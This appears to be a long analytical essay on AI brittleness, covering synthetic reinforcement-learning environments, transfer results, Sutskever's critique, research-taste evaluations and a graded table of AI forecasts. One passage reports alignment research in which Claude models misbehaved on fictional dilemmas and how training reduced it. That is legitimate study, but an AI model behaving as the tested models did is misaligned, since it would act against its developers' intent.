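1. For a subject such as travel planning, the model collects data from the web and puts it in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the database, such as one that lists a city's hotels.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution has to work through the tools and pass the check, or the model revises it or the checking program.
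4. It makes the task harder in stages, and adds tools if the task needs them.

One of the finished tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan is hard, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417.

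DeepSeek then tested for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those a model trained on. It took a version of its model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it on these tasks alone. The model's scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, whose tools had not appeared in the training. An earlier DeepSeek model, trained by reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments, showed no such improvement.

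Practice with many invented tools carried over to unfamiliar tools, while practice at searching and coding did not, which is good evidence that variety matters. But the two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The outside benchmarks also consisted of calling tools to complete a request, which the model had practised.

Other projects have made environments even easier to generate. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. A language model simulates the tools, so nobody has to program them. *DIVE* (2026) describes running the tools first and then writing a task that fits the results, which guarantees that each task has a solution. Quantity is no longer the main difficulty, but a model that writes environments may leave out the same unusual situations that a human author would, just as Open Mind's volunteers could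 only enter facts they thought of.

### A simulated computer shop

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, took the opposite approach and built one detailed environment with experts' help. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The model answers customer-support requests. A language model grades each answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Partial credit reduces the problem of zero advantages, since two attempts can get different rewards even if neither passes.

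The environment includes some of the traps found in real company software. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product. The search tool returned at most ten results, a limit GPT-5.2 had set itself, and those ten went back only to 18 November. GPT-5.2 still treated the list as complete. An employee would probably have been suspicious of a list of exactly ten.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, then tested it on 150 other tasks from the same shop and on outside benchmarks.

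| Test | What it shares with the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | The same shop, records and tools | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Parallel | Making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | Making single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks, but in 32 other applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

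The 11-point gain on Corecraft shows that the model didn't just memorise the 1,000 tasks, but it is still an improvement inside the model's coverage. The evidence of transfer is in the other rows. Toolathlon is the most interesting because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with computer parts. The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, where the share of tasks it solved on all three tries rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

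The model still failed about three-quarters of the time on Toolathlon. It did worst on tasks that involved using the note-taking program Notion or monitoring computer systems, though there were only nine of those tasks. Mehta and colleagues suggest that such work may need its own training environments, which would again mean treating brittleness with more training data.

Surge AI's researchers credit the transfer to Corecraft's realism, varied tasks and expert grading. They may be right, but they didn't train the model on a cheaper or less realistic version for comparison, and the company has an obvious interest in that explanation. Any long practice with tools might have produced some of the same gains.

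### Longer lists and different rules

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, tested more directly whether the number of environments matters. They turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments, each able to generate unlimited new versions of its problem. For example, an environment about finding the largest sum in a list can produce lists of any length. After each round, the software adjusts the difficulty *d*:

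new *d* = old *d* + β × (model's accuracy − target accuracy)

The constant β sets how quickly the difficulty changes. The lists get longer when the model gets more right than the target, and shorter when it gets fewer right. This keeps most tasks in the range where some attempts succeed and others fail. When an environment's difficulty stops rising, the software replaces it with another.

Two small models trained on SCALER's environments scored higher on average on five outside benchmarks as the number of environments rose from 8 to 2,739, with the training budget held fixed. Three of the benchmarks cover mathematics and two cover broader knowledge and reasoning, so practice on programming problems carried over to other subjects. With all the environments, the larger model's average rose from 35.9% to 54.3%. But ordinary reinforcement learning on a collection of 7,500 mathematics problems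 raised it to 52.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the new environments. On one of the three mathematics tests, training on the mathematics collections also produced higher scores than SCALER did.

Xu and colleagues point out that harder versions of a problem don't add much variety. A model can learn the pattern once and then apply it to longer lists. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, go further and argue that developers should vary the rules under which an agent works. They separate three things that a developer can increase, which a support job like Corecraft's can illustrate:

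- **Attempts.** The model handles the same refund request many more times.
- **Tasks.** It also handles exchanges, late deliveries and complaints, using the same tools.
- **Environments.** The rules change. Refunds now need a manager's approval, say, or the search tool stops giving warnings when it cuts off a list.

Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them. A thousand copies of a shop with different internal code but identical behaviour would count as one environment. This is a sensible way to decide what counts as a kind of case, a problem that also made it hard to say when a driverless car had covered roadworks.

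The paper measures how badly an agent copes with new rules by the average size of the difference between its average score in the environment where it trained and its score in each of many others. Training on more tasks in the original environment can raise the first score without reducing these differences. This follows from the definitions and doesn't show how large the differences are in practice. The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, though DeepSeek's results fit its argument.

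Zhang and colleagues also accept several objections. A company whose software rarely changes may get most of what it needs from more tasks under fixed rules. Agents may learn more from a few carefully designed environments than from many generated ones. They may also learn quirks of artificial environments that are useless on real websites. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that have to adapt when the rules change, which is also when brittleness is most likely to appear.

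### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs its rival Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known criticism of this kind of training in an interview on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025; transcript in Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests yet made basic mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

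He offered a possible explanation. In pretraining, developers used all the text they could get, but in reinforcement learning they have to choose what to train on. Because they want good scores when they release a model, they take inspiration from the tests. If models also generalise poorly from their training, they will do well on the tests and less well on everything else.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models are like the first student, but even more extreme. He also noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, partly because they can already sense when they are driving badly.

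Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested two ways to respond. Developers could widen the set of environments to cover good judgement about software as well as contests, or they could look for a way of learning in which practice in one environment improves performance in others. Sutskever favoured the second and said he had ideas about how to do it but couldn't discuss them.

Sutskever's criticism was influential, and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*, reported growing doubts among researchers soon afterwards. But he argued from experience and analogy, and presented his claim as a possibility. His company was also raising money to pursue a different approach.

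People who build environments mostly take Patel's first option. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two leaders of the company Prime Intellect, describes building environments as the new data labelling, a routine input that every developer will need. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that share common skills, and described a move towards coding environments that include the code-hosting, planning and editing tools of a real software team. One interviewee agreed with part of Sutskever's complaint, saying that mathematics tasks were easy to make but didn't transfer as well to other abilities.

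The transfer results show that practice in one environment can teach a model something useful elsewhere, but they only partly address Sutskever's complaint. The gains outside Corecraft were smaller than the gain inside it, and they came on other tasks that involve using software through tools. Sutskever was concerned with the much larger gap between solving contest problems and having good judgement.

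### Mathematics and code in 2026

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a program can often check the result. DeepSeek trained a variant of its 2025 model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone. The variant scored 35 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

A year later, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. The result went well beyond the known techniques that the first student in Sutskever's comparison has memorised.

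Progress in programming was also fast. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a project of about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days. This kind of job is unusually easy to check, because the new program should behave like the old one.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from RL environments and how much from better pretraining or more compute. But the progress is evidence against the view that training on checkable tasks produces models that do well only on narrow tests, at least in subjects where answers can be checked.

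### Judging which research is worth doing

Research judgement is a harder test, because it can take years to find out whether a project was a good idea. Two evaluations from 2026 reached very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

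*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. There were no experimental results to check the answers against, so experienced researchers' preferences served as the right answers. The researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs.

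Claude Fable 5, the best-performing model, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. On 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 69% of the time. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

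Newer models did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and other new models scored near chance.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a score of 60% could reflect very little skill and a score slightly below 50% could be bad luck. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks for disagreeing with them. Still, if models had improved at this task as quickly as they did in *TasteVal*, the improvement should have been visible even in a small test.

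*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The two evaluations suggest that the boundary is slightly different and depends on whether somebody can measure success, even when there are many ways to achieve it. *TasteVal*'s tasks were open-ended, but each experiment produced a result that the model could learn from and the evaluators could measure. *TASTE* provided no result for either purpose.

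That makes it difficult to improve judgement by adding more data and environments. A developer could reward a model for agreeing with researchers, but the model might instead learn the tastes of a few people or the style of the proposals they like. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers said it was unclear how far improvement on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would carry over to others, and thought models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

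### Training a model to behave well

Alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, has a similar problem. When a model misbehaves in a certain situation, its developer can train it on more situations like that one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) compared this approach with less direct methods by testing older Claude models on fictional dilemmas.

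Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it, but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

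The advice may have worked better because giving it requires reasons, and a reason can apply to cases that look nothing like the training examples. If so, what a model practises can matter more than how closely the practice resembles the situations where it fails. This is encouraging for Sutskever's hope that models could learn more from less data.

Reinforcement learning on many environments is far from a general solution. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

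## Forecasts that coverage would end brittleness, and how they fared

People have been predicting when brittleness would end since the 1980s. Some forecasts were about whether a system could do a task at all, and others were about how reliably it would do it. These differ because a system may solve a problem once and still get it wrong half the time.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities were mostly too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and himself, and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Forecasts of AI's reliability have a different record. The table includes both kinds, and some forecasts by people who expected the methods to fail.

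| Forecast | Due | Stated condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: a system with human-level breadth of knowledge | About 2007 | A decade of hand-coding, then a decade of learning from language | Missed |
| Lenat, 1995: reading and machine learning extend Cyc | From the mid-1990s | About a million hand-written assertions | Missed, although Cyc met the condition |
| Lenat, 2016: Cyc is ready for commercial work | 2016 | None | Too vague to score |
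| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | None | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Approval from regulators | Missed |
| Sam Altman, 2021: programs read legal documents and give medical advice | 2026 | None | Met |
| Gary Marcus, 2022: scaling may be near diminishing returns | None | None | Wrong about ability |
| A blog reader, 2022: image models will not master complex prompts | June 2025 | None | Wrong on the agreed test |
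| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023: hallucinations largely eliminated | 2025 | None | Missed in the ordinary sense |
| Altman, 2023: hallucinations no longer worth discussing | Mid-2025 | None | Missed |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Rapid growth in AI hardware | Missed |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | None | Happened by October 2026 |
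| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | None | 94% by September 2026 |

### Cyc's three dates

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that hand-coding and then learning from language might each take about a decade and would produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Cyc fell short of that even though it eventually cost about four times their estimate, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failure.

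The 1995 forecast is more informative because Cyc by then had about a million hand-written assertions, the number Lenat had expected to be enough for reading and machine learning to start adding knowledge in the mid-1990s. He wrote that Cyc was approaching this point and that his team had very high hopes for the next ten years. Cyc grew to many times that size, but it never came to learn mostly by reading.

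The 1995 article also describes what a word processor might do with Cyc's help a decade later, such as noticing when an author promised to discuss something "later" and never did. Language models can do this now, but they learned from ordinary text, without the hand-written start that Lenat thought necessary. He had written that language understanding and machine learning "would probably never scale up".

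By 2016, Lenat was talking about the "doneness of Cyc". He believed that most of the missing knowledge belonged to specialities such as finance or oncology, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). A company called Lucid planned to sell the technology and was developing a personal assistant that would make fewer foolish mistakes than Apple's Siri. It was also working with banks to detect insider trading. Its system had flagged one possible case because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other.

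A claim that a system is ready for work is too weak to score, because one paying customer would make it true. The assistant would have been a fairer test, and no assistant built on Cyc came into wide use. Lucid also had to interview experts and add documents for each new customer, which is much like the work general knowledge was supposed to reduce.

### Driving and radiology

Musk, who runs Tesla, estimated in his "Master Plan, Part Deux" (2016) that regulators around the world would approve self-driving after about 6 billion miles of driving, which Tesla's customers would supply. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

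In January 2026 Musk said that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a long tail. His two mileage figures are for slightly different things, approval and safety, but if the requirement rises as the fleet approaches it, the forecast can't be proved wrong. Waymo's cars now crash much less often than human drivers, but driverless cars became safe on average well after the promised dates, and roadworks still cause them trouble.

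Radiology looked easier, since a scan is a single picture and hospitals have millions of them. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that no radiologist had been replaced. He described systems that misread dirt on an image, which a radiologist would recognise as a glitch, and noted that most systems used little or none of the patient's written history. More scans would help a system handle dirt, but they wouldn't give it the patient's history.

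### Hallucinations by 2025

Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that the hallucinations of large language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and Marcus offered to bet $25,000. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

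The forecast failed, in the ordinary sense of its words. In November 2025, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half the questions on the AA-Omniscience test. Willison (2025) describes a report for the Australian government that its publisher had to replace in September 2025 because some of the citations were wrong.

Under the 20% definition, whether the forecast came true depends on the questions. Leading models probably made mistakes on far fewer than 20% of everyday questions in 2025. AA-Omniscience is deliberately difficult, but Claude 4.5 Haiku still got only about 22% of its questions wrong, mainly because it declined to answer most of them. A model could therefore meet Suleyman's definition by refusing to answer, which is safer than guessing but doesn't mean it knows more.

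Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar forecast that month in New Delhi. A professor whose AI systems invent recipes asked him about made-up ingredients, and Altman thought the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*). Models did improve, but after his deadline had passed, OpenAI was still publishing research on why they hallucinate.

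Crovitz himself forecast that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. He reasoned that companies and governments would pay only for trustworthy answers. He also had a commercial interest, as co-head of a company that licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in its chatbot. His forecast is too vague to score, because almost any improvement would count as beginning to stop.

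### What the scaling hypothesis promised

Early proponents of the scaling hypothesis promised much more about ability than about reliability. The scaling laws published in 2020 predicted a network's average loss, which is a poor guide to how often it will fail at a particular job. Hinton said in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", but he didn't say by when or how the claim could be tested.

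Altman was more specific in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He wrote that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Both had happened well before 2026. The legal research tools of 2024 still made frequent mistakes, but this doesn't count against his forecast, because he hadn't said how accurate the programs would be.

A stronger version of the hypothesis, which Surge AI attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, does concern errors. Alexander argued in 2022 that more data and computing would largely fix the errors models were making then, without a fundamentally different kind of model. Researchers can test this on any error recorded at the time, but the claim doesn't address whether larger models will make new mistakes on harder tasks.

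### A raven with a key in its mouth

Alexander tested his view with a bet. In June 2022, image generators could draw all the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. When he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut wore the lipstick. A reader named Vitor replied that truly solving this looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a full artificial intelligence.

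The two of them agreed on five descriptions. One asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven, perched on a woman's shoulder, held a key in its mouth. By June 2025, a model had to get at least three of the five completely right, with ten attempts at each. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results:

| Date | Descriptions drawn correctly | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
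| June 2022 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | 1 | Surge AI's staff |
| January 2024 | 2 | Surge AI's staff |
| December 2024 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | 5 | Alexander, with the bet's official judge agreeing that he had won |

Alexander had claimed victory in September 2022, but Surge AI's staff overruled him. He was right about the bet, but he had originally expected the problem to go away within months, and it took longer. The 85 forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) also expected faster progress, giving a 90% chance that a model would win during 2023, but none did.

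The terms of the bet measured ability, because one good picture in ten was enough. If a model draws a description correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that draws a given description correctly only 20% of the time would still pass on it 89% of the time, because it needs only one correct picture out of ten. To have the same chance of getting all ten right, it would need to be correct about 99% of the time. The 2025 model did better than the terms required, drawing all five descriptions correctly on its first try.

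It still failed on a longer description Alexander wrote later, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and the raven with its key. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics, but disputed that AI had mastered building a whole out of its parts. By April 2026 a newer model could draw a pelican riding a bicycle while carrying an astronaut, who was carrying a horse, with a police car chasing them (Willison (2026) shows the picture). Failures now occur in more crowded scenes, though no one seems to have measured how often.

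### The sceptics' record

Marcus's 2022 essay was more cautious than its title. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" near the point of diminishing returns. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and added that the person was dead.

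This was wrong as a forecast about ability, since reasoning in particular improved greatly over the next four years. His warning that trustworthy AI would not come easily has held up much better, and he made it when many people in the industry expected the opposite.

Marcus has since described the essay's claim more narrowly. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main point in 2022 was that scaling the training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. The first claim is almost impossible to test now, because developers added reinforcement learning, search and the ability to run programs as well as more data. Marcus can fairly point out that running a program is a form of symbol manipulation, which he had recommended combining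 with deep learning.

Critics have mostly been wrong about particular tasks. A reader in the same discussion reported that current models had no difficulty with the examples Marcus once used to show that GPT-2 was unreliable. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". The progress happened, and Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted it.

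Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper briefly lists examples of wishful thinking about easy routes to intelligence, including "If only our neural net were big enough." They were right that the networks of the time were far too small, but size turned out to matter much more than they thought.

The linguist Emily Bender said in O'Brien's 2023 article that hallucination "isn't fixable". This forecast has no deadline, so it can't yet be shown wrong. Her more useful prediction was that better models would fail in more obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice. This fits the evidence that models do worse on rare facts. Her claim that correct answers are correct "by chance" is hard to reconcile with a model that answers 68% of difficult factual questions correctly.

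### The speed of progress in mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel he had joined. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. He often guessed halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. When scores are low and growing by a constant factor, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%.

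Progress on open problems surprised people even more. Researchers surveyed in December 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences, gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. Todd had given that a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

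Scores also rose quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The best score in Phan and colleagues' January 2025 paper introducing the test was 8%. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. The newer model could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Forecasters did not always underestimate benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research, too low on tests of hacking and computer use, and too high on a test of fixing software bugs. The group was unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform people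 at every task by 2030.

A few forecasts predicted faster gains in AI ability than occurred. One was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to automate its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

### Whether the errors ran in opposite directions

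The four forecasts in the table that depended mainly on reliability were all too optimistic: Hinton's, Musk's about robotaxis, Suleyman's, and Altman's about hallucinations. Recent forecasts of scores and proofs were more often too pessimistic.

The pattern is weaker over a longer period. Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast AI's abilities and were decades too optimistic. Hinton's forecast could also count as an ability forecast. Marcus doubted that scaling would lead to safe driving, and Waymo's crash record is at least partly evidence against that kind of pessimism, although Waymo relied on more than scaling.

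Another problem is that company leaders, who had something to sell, made three of the four reliability forecasts, while panels and independent writers made most of the recent ones about benchmarks. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about ability as well. He estimated that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their commercial interest may therefore explain some of the optimism about reliability.

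The choice of forecasts can completely change the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. Todd covered much of the same period and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Bold promises from famous people are likely to be too optimistic, whereas a panel's median leaves out the extremes. The table here is also hand-picked and includes several forecasts because they were well known for failing. Four misses out of four would be suggestive in a random sample, but here they only illustrate the pattern.

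Measurements of everyday work provide independent evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Not all of this gap is unreliability, because the companies' tasks are messier than the benchmark's and staff may give AI a harder mix of work. But the gap is still much too large to ignore when using benchmark trends to predict what AI will do in practice.

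However, three leading AI companies had combined revenue of $30.4 billion a year by the end of 2025, almost twice the $16 billion that Epoch AI's forecasters expected. Customers evidently found the models useful despite their mistakes.

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reports that in 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and that he now expects it to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the earlier forecast as mostly false, but adds that AI's "jagged capabilities" make it hard to evaluate. If a system can prove new theorems but miscounts coffee mugs that a child could count, whether it is smarter than any human depends on the test.

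A better test is due at the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks. He will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. Several tasks require reliability as well as ability, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or producing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance.

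In September 2026 Marcus, who is a party to the bet, put the number of tasks AI had solved at approximately zero. The judges have not yet ruled on any of the tasks. One task is to translate published proofs into a form a computer can check. AI may be close on this one, since a month later OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a computer-checked version. But the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, and a system that translated each paper correctly 95% of the time would fail that test in nearly two attempts out of three.
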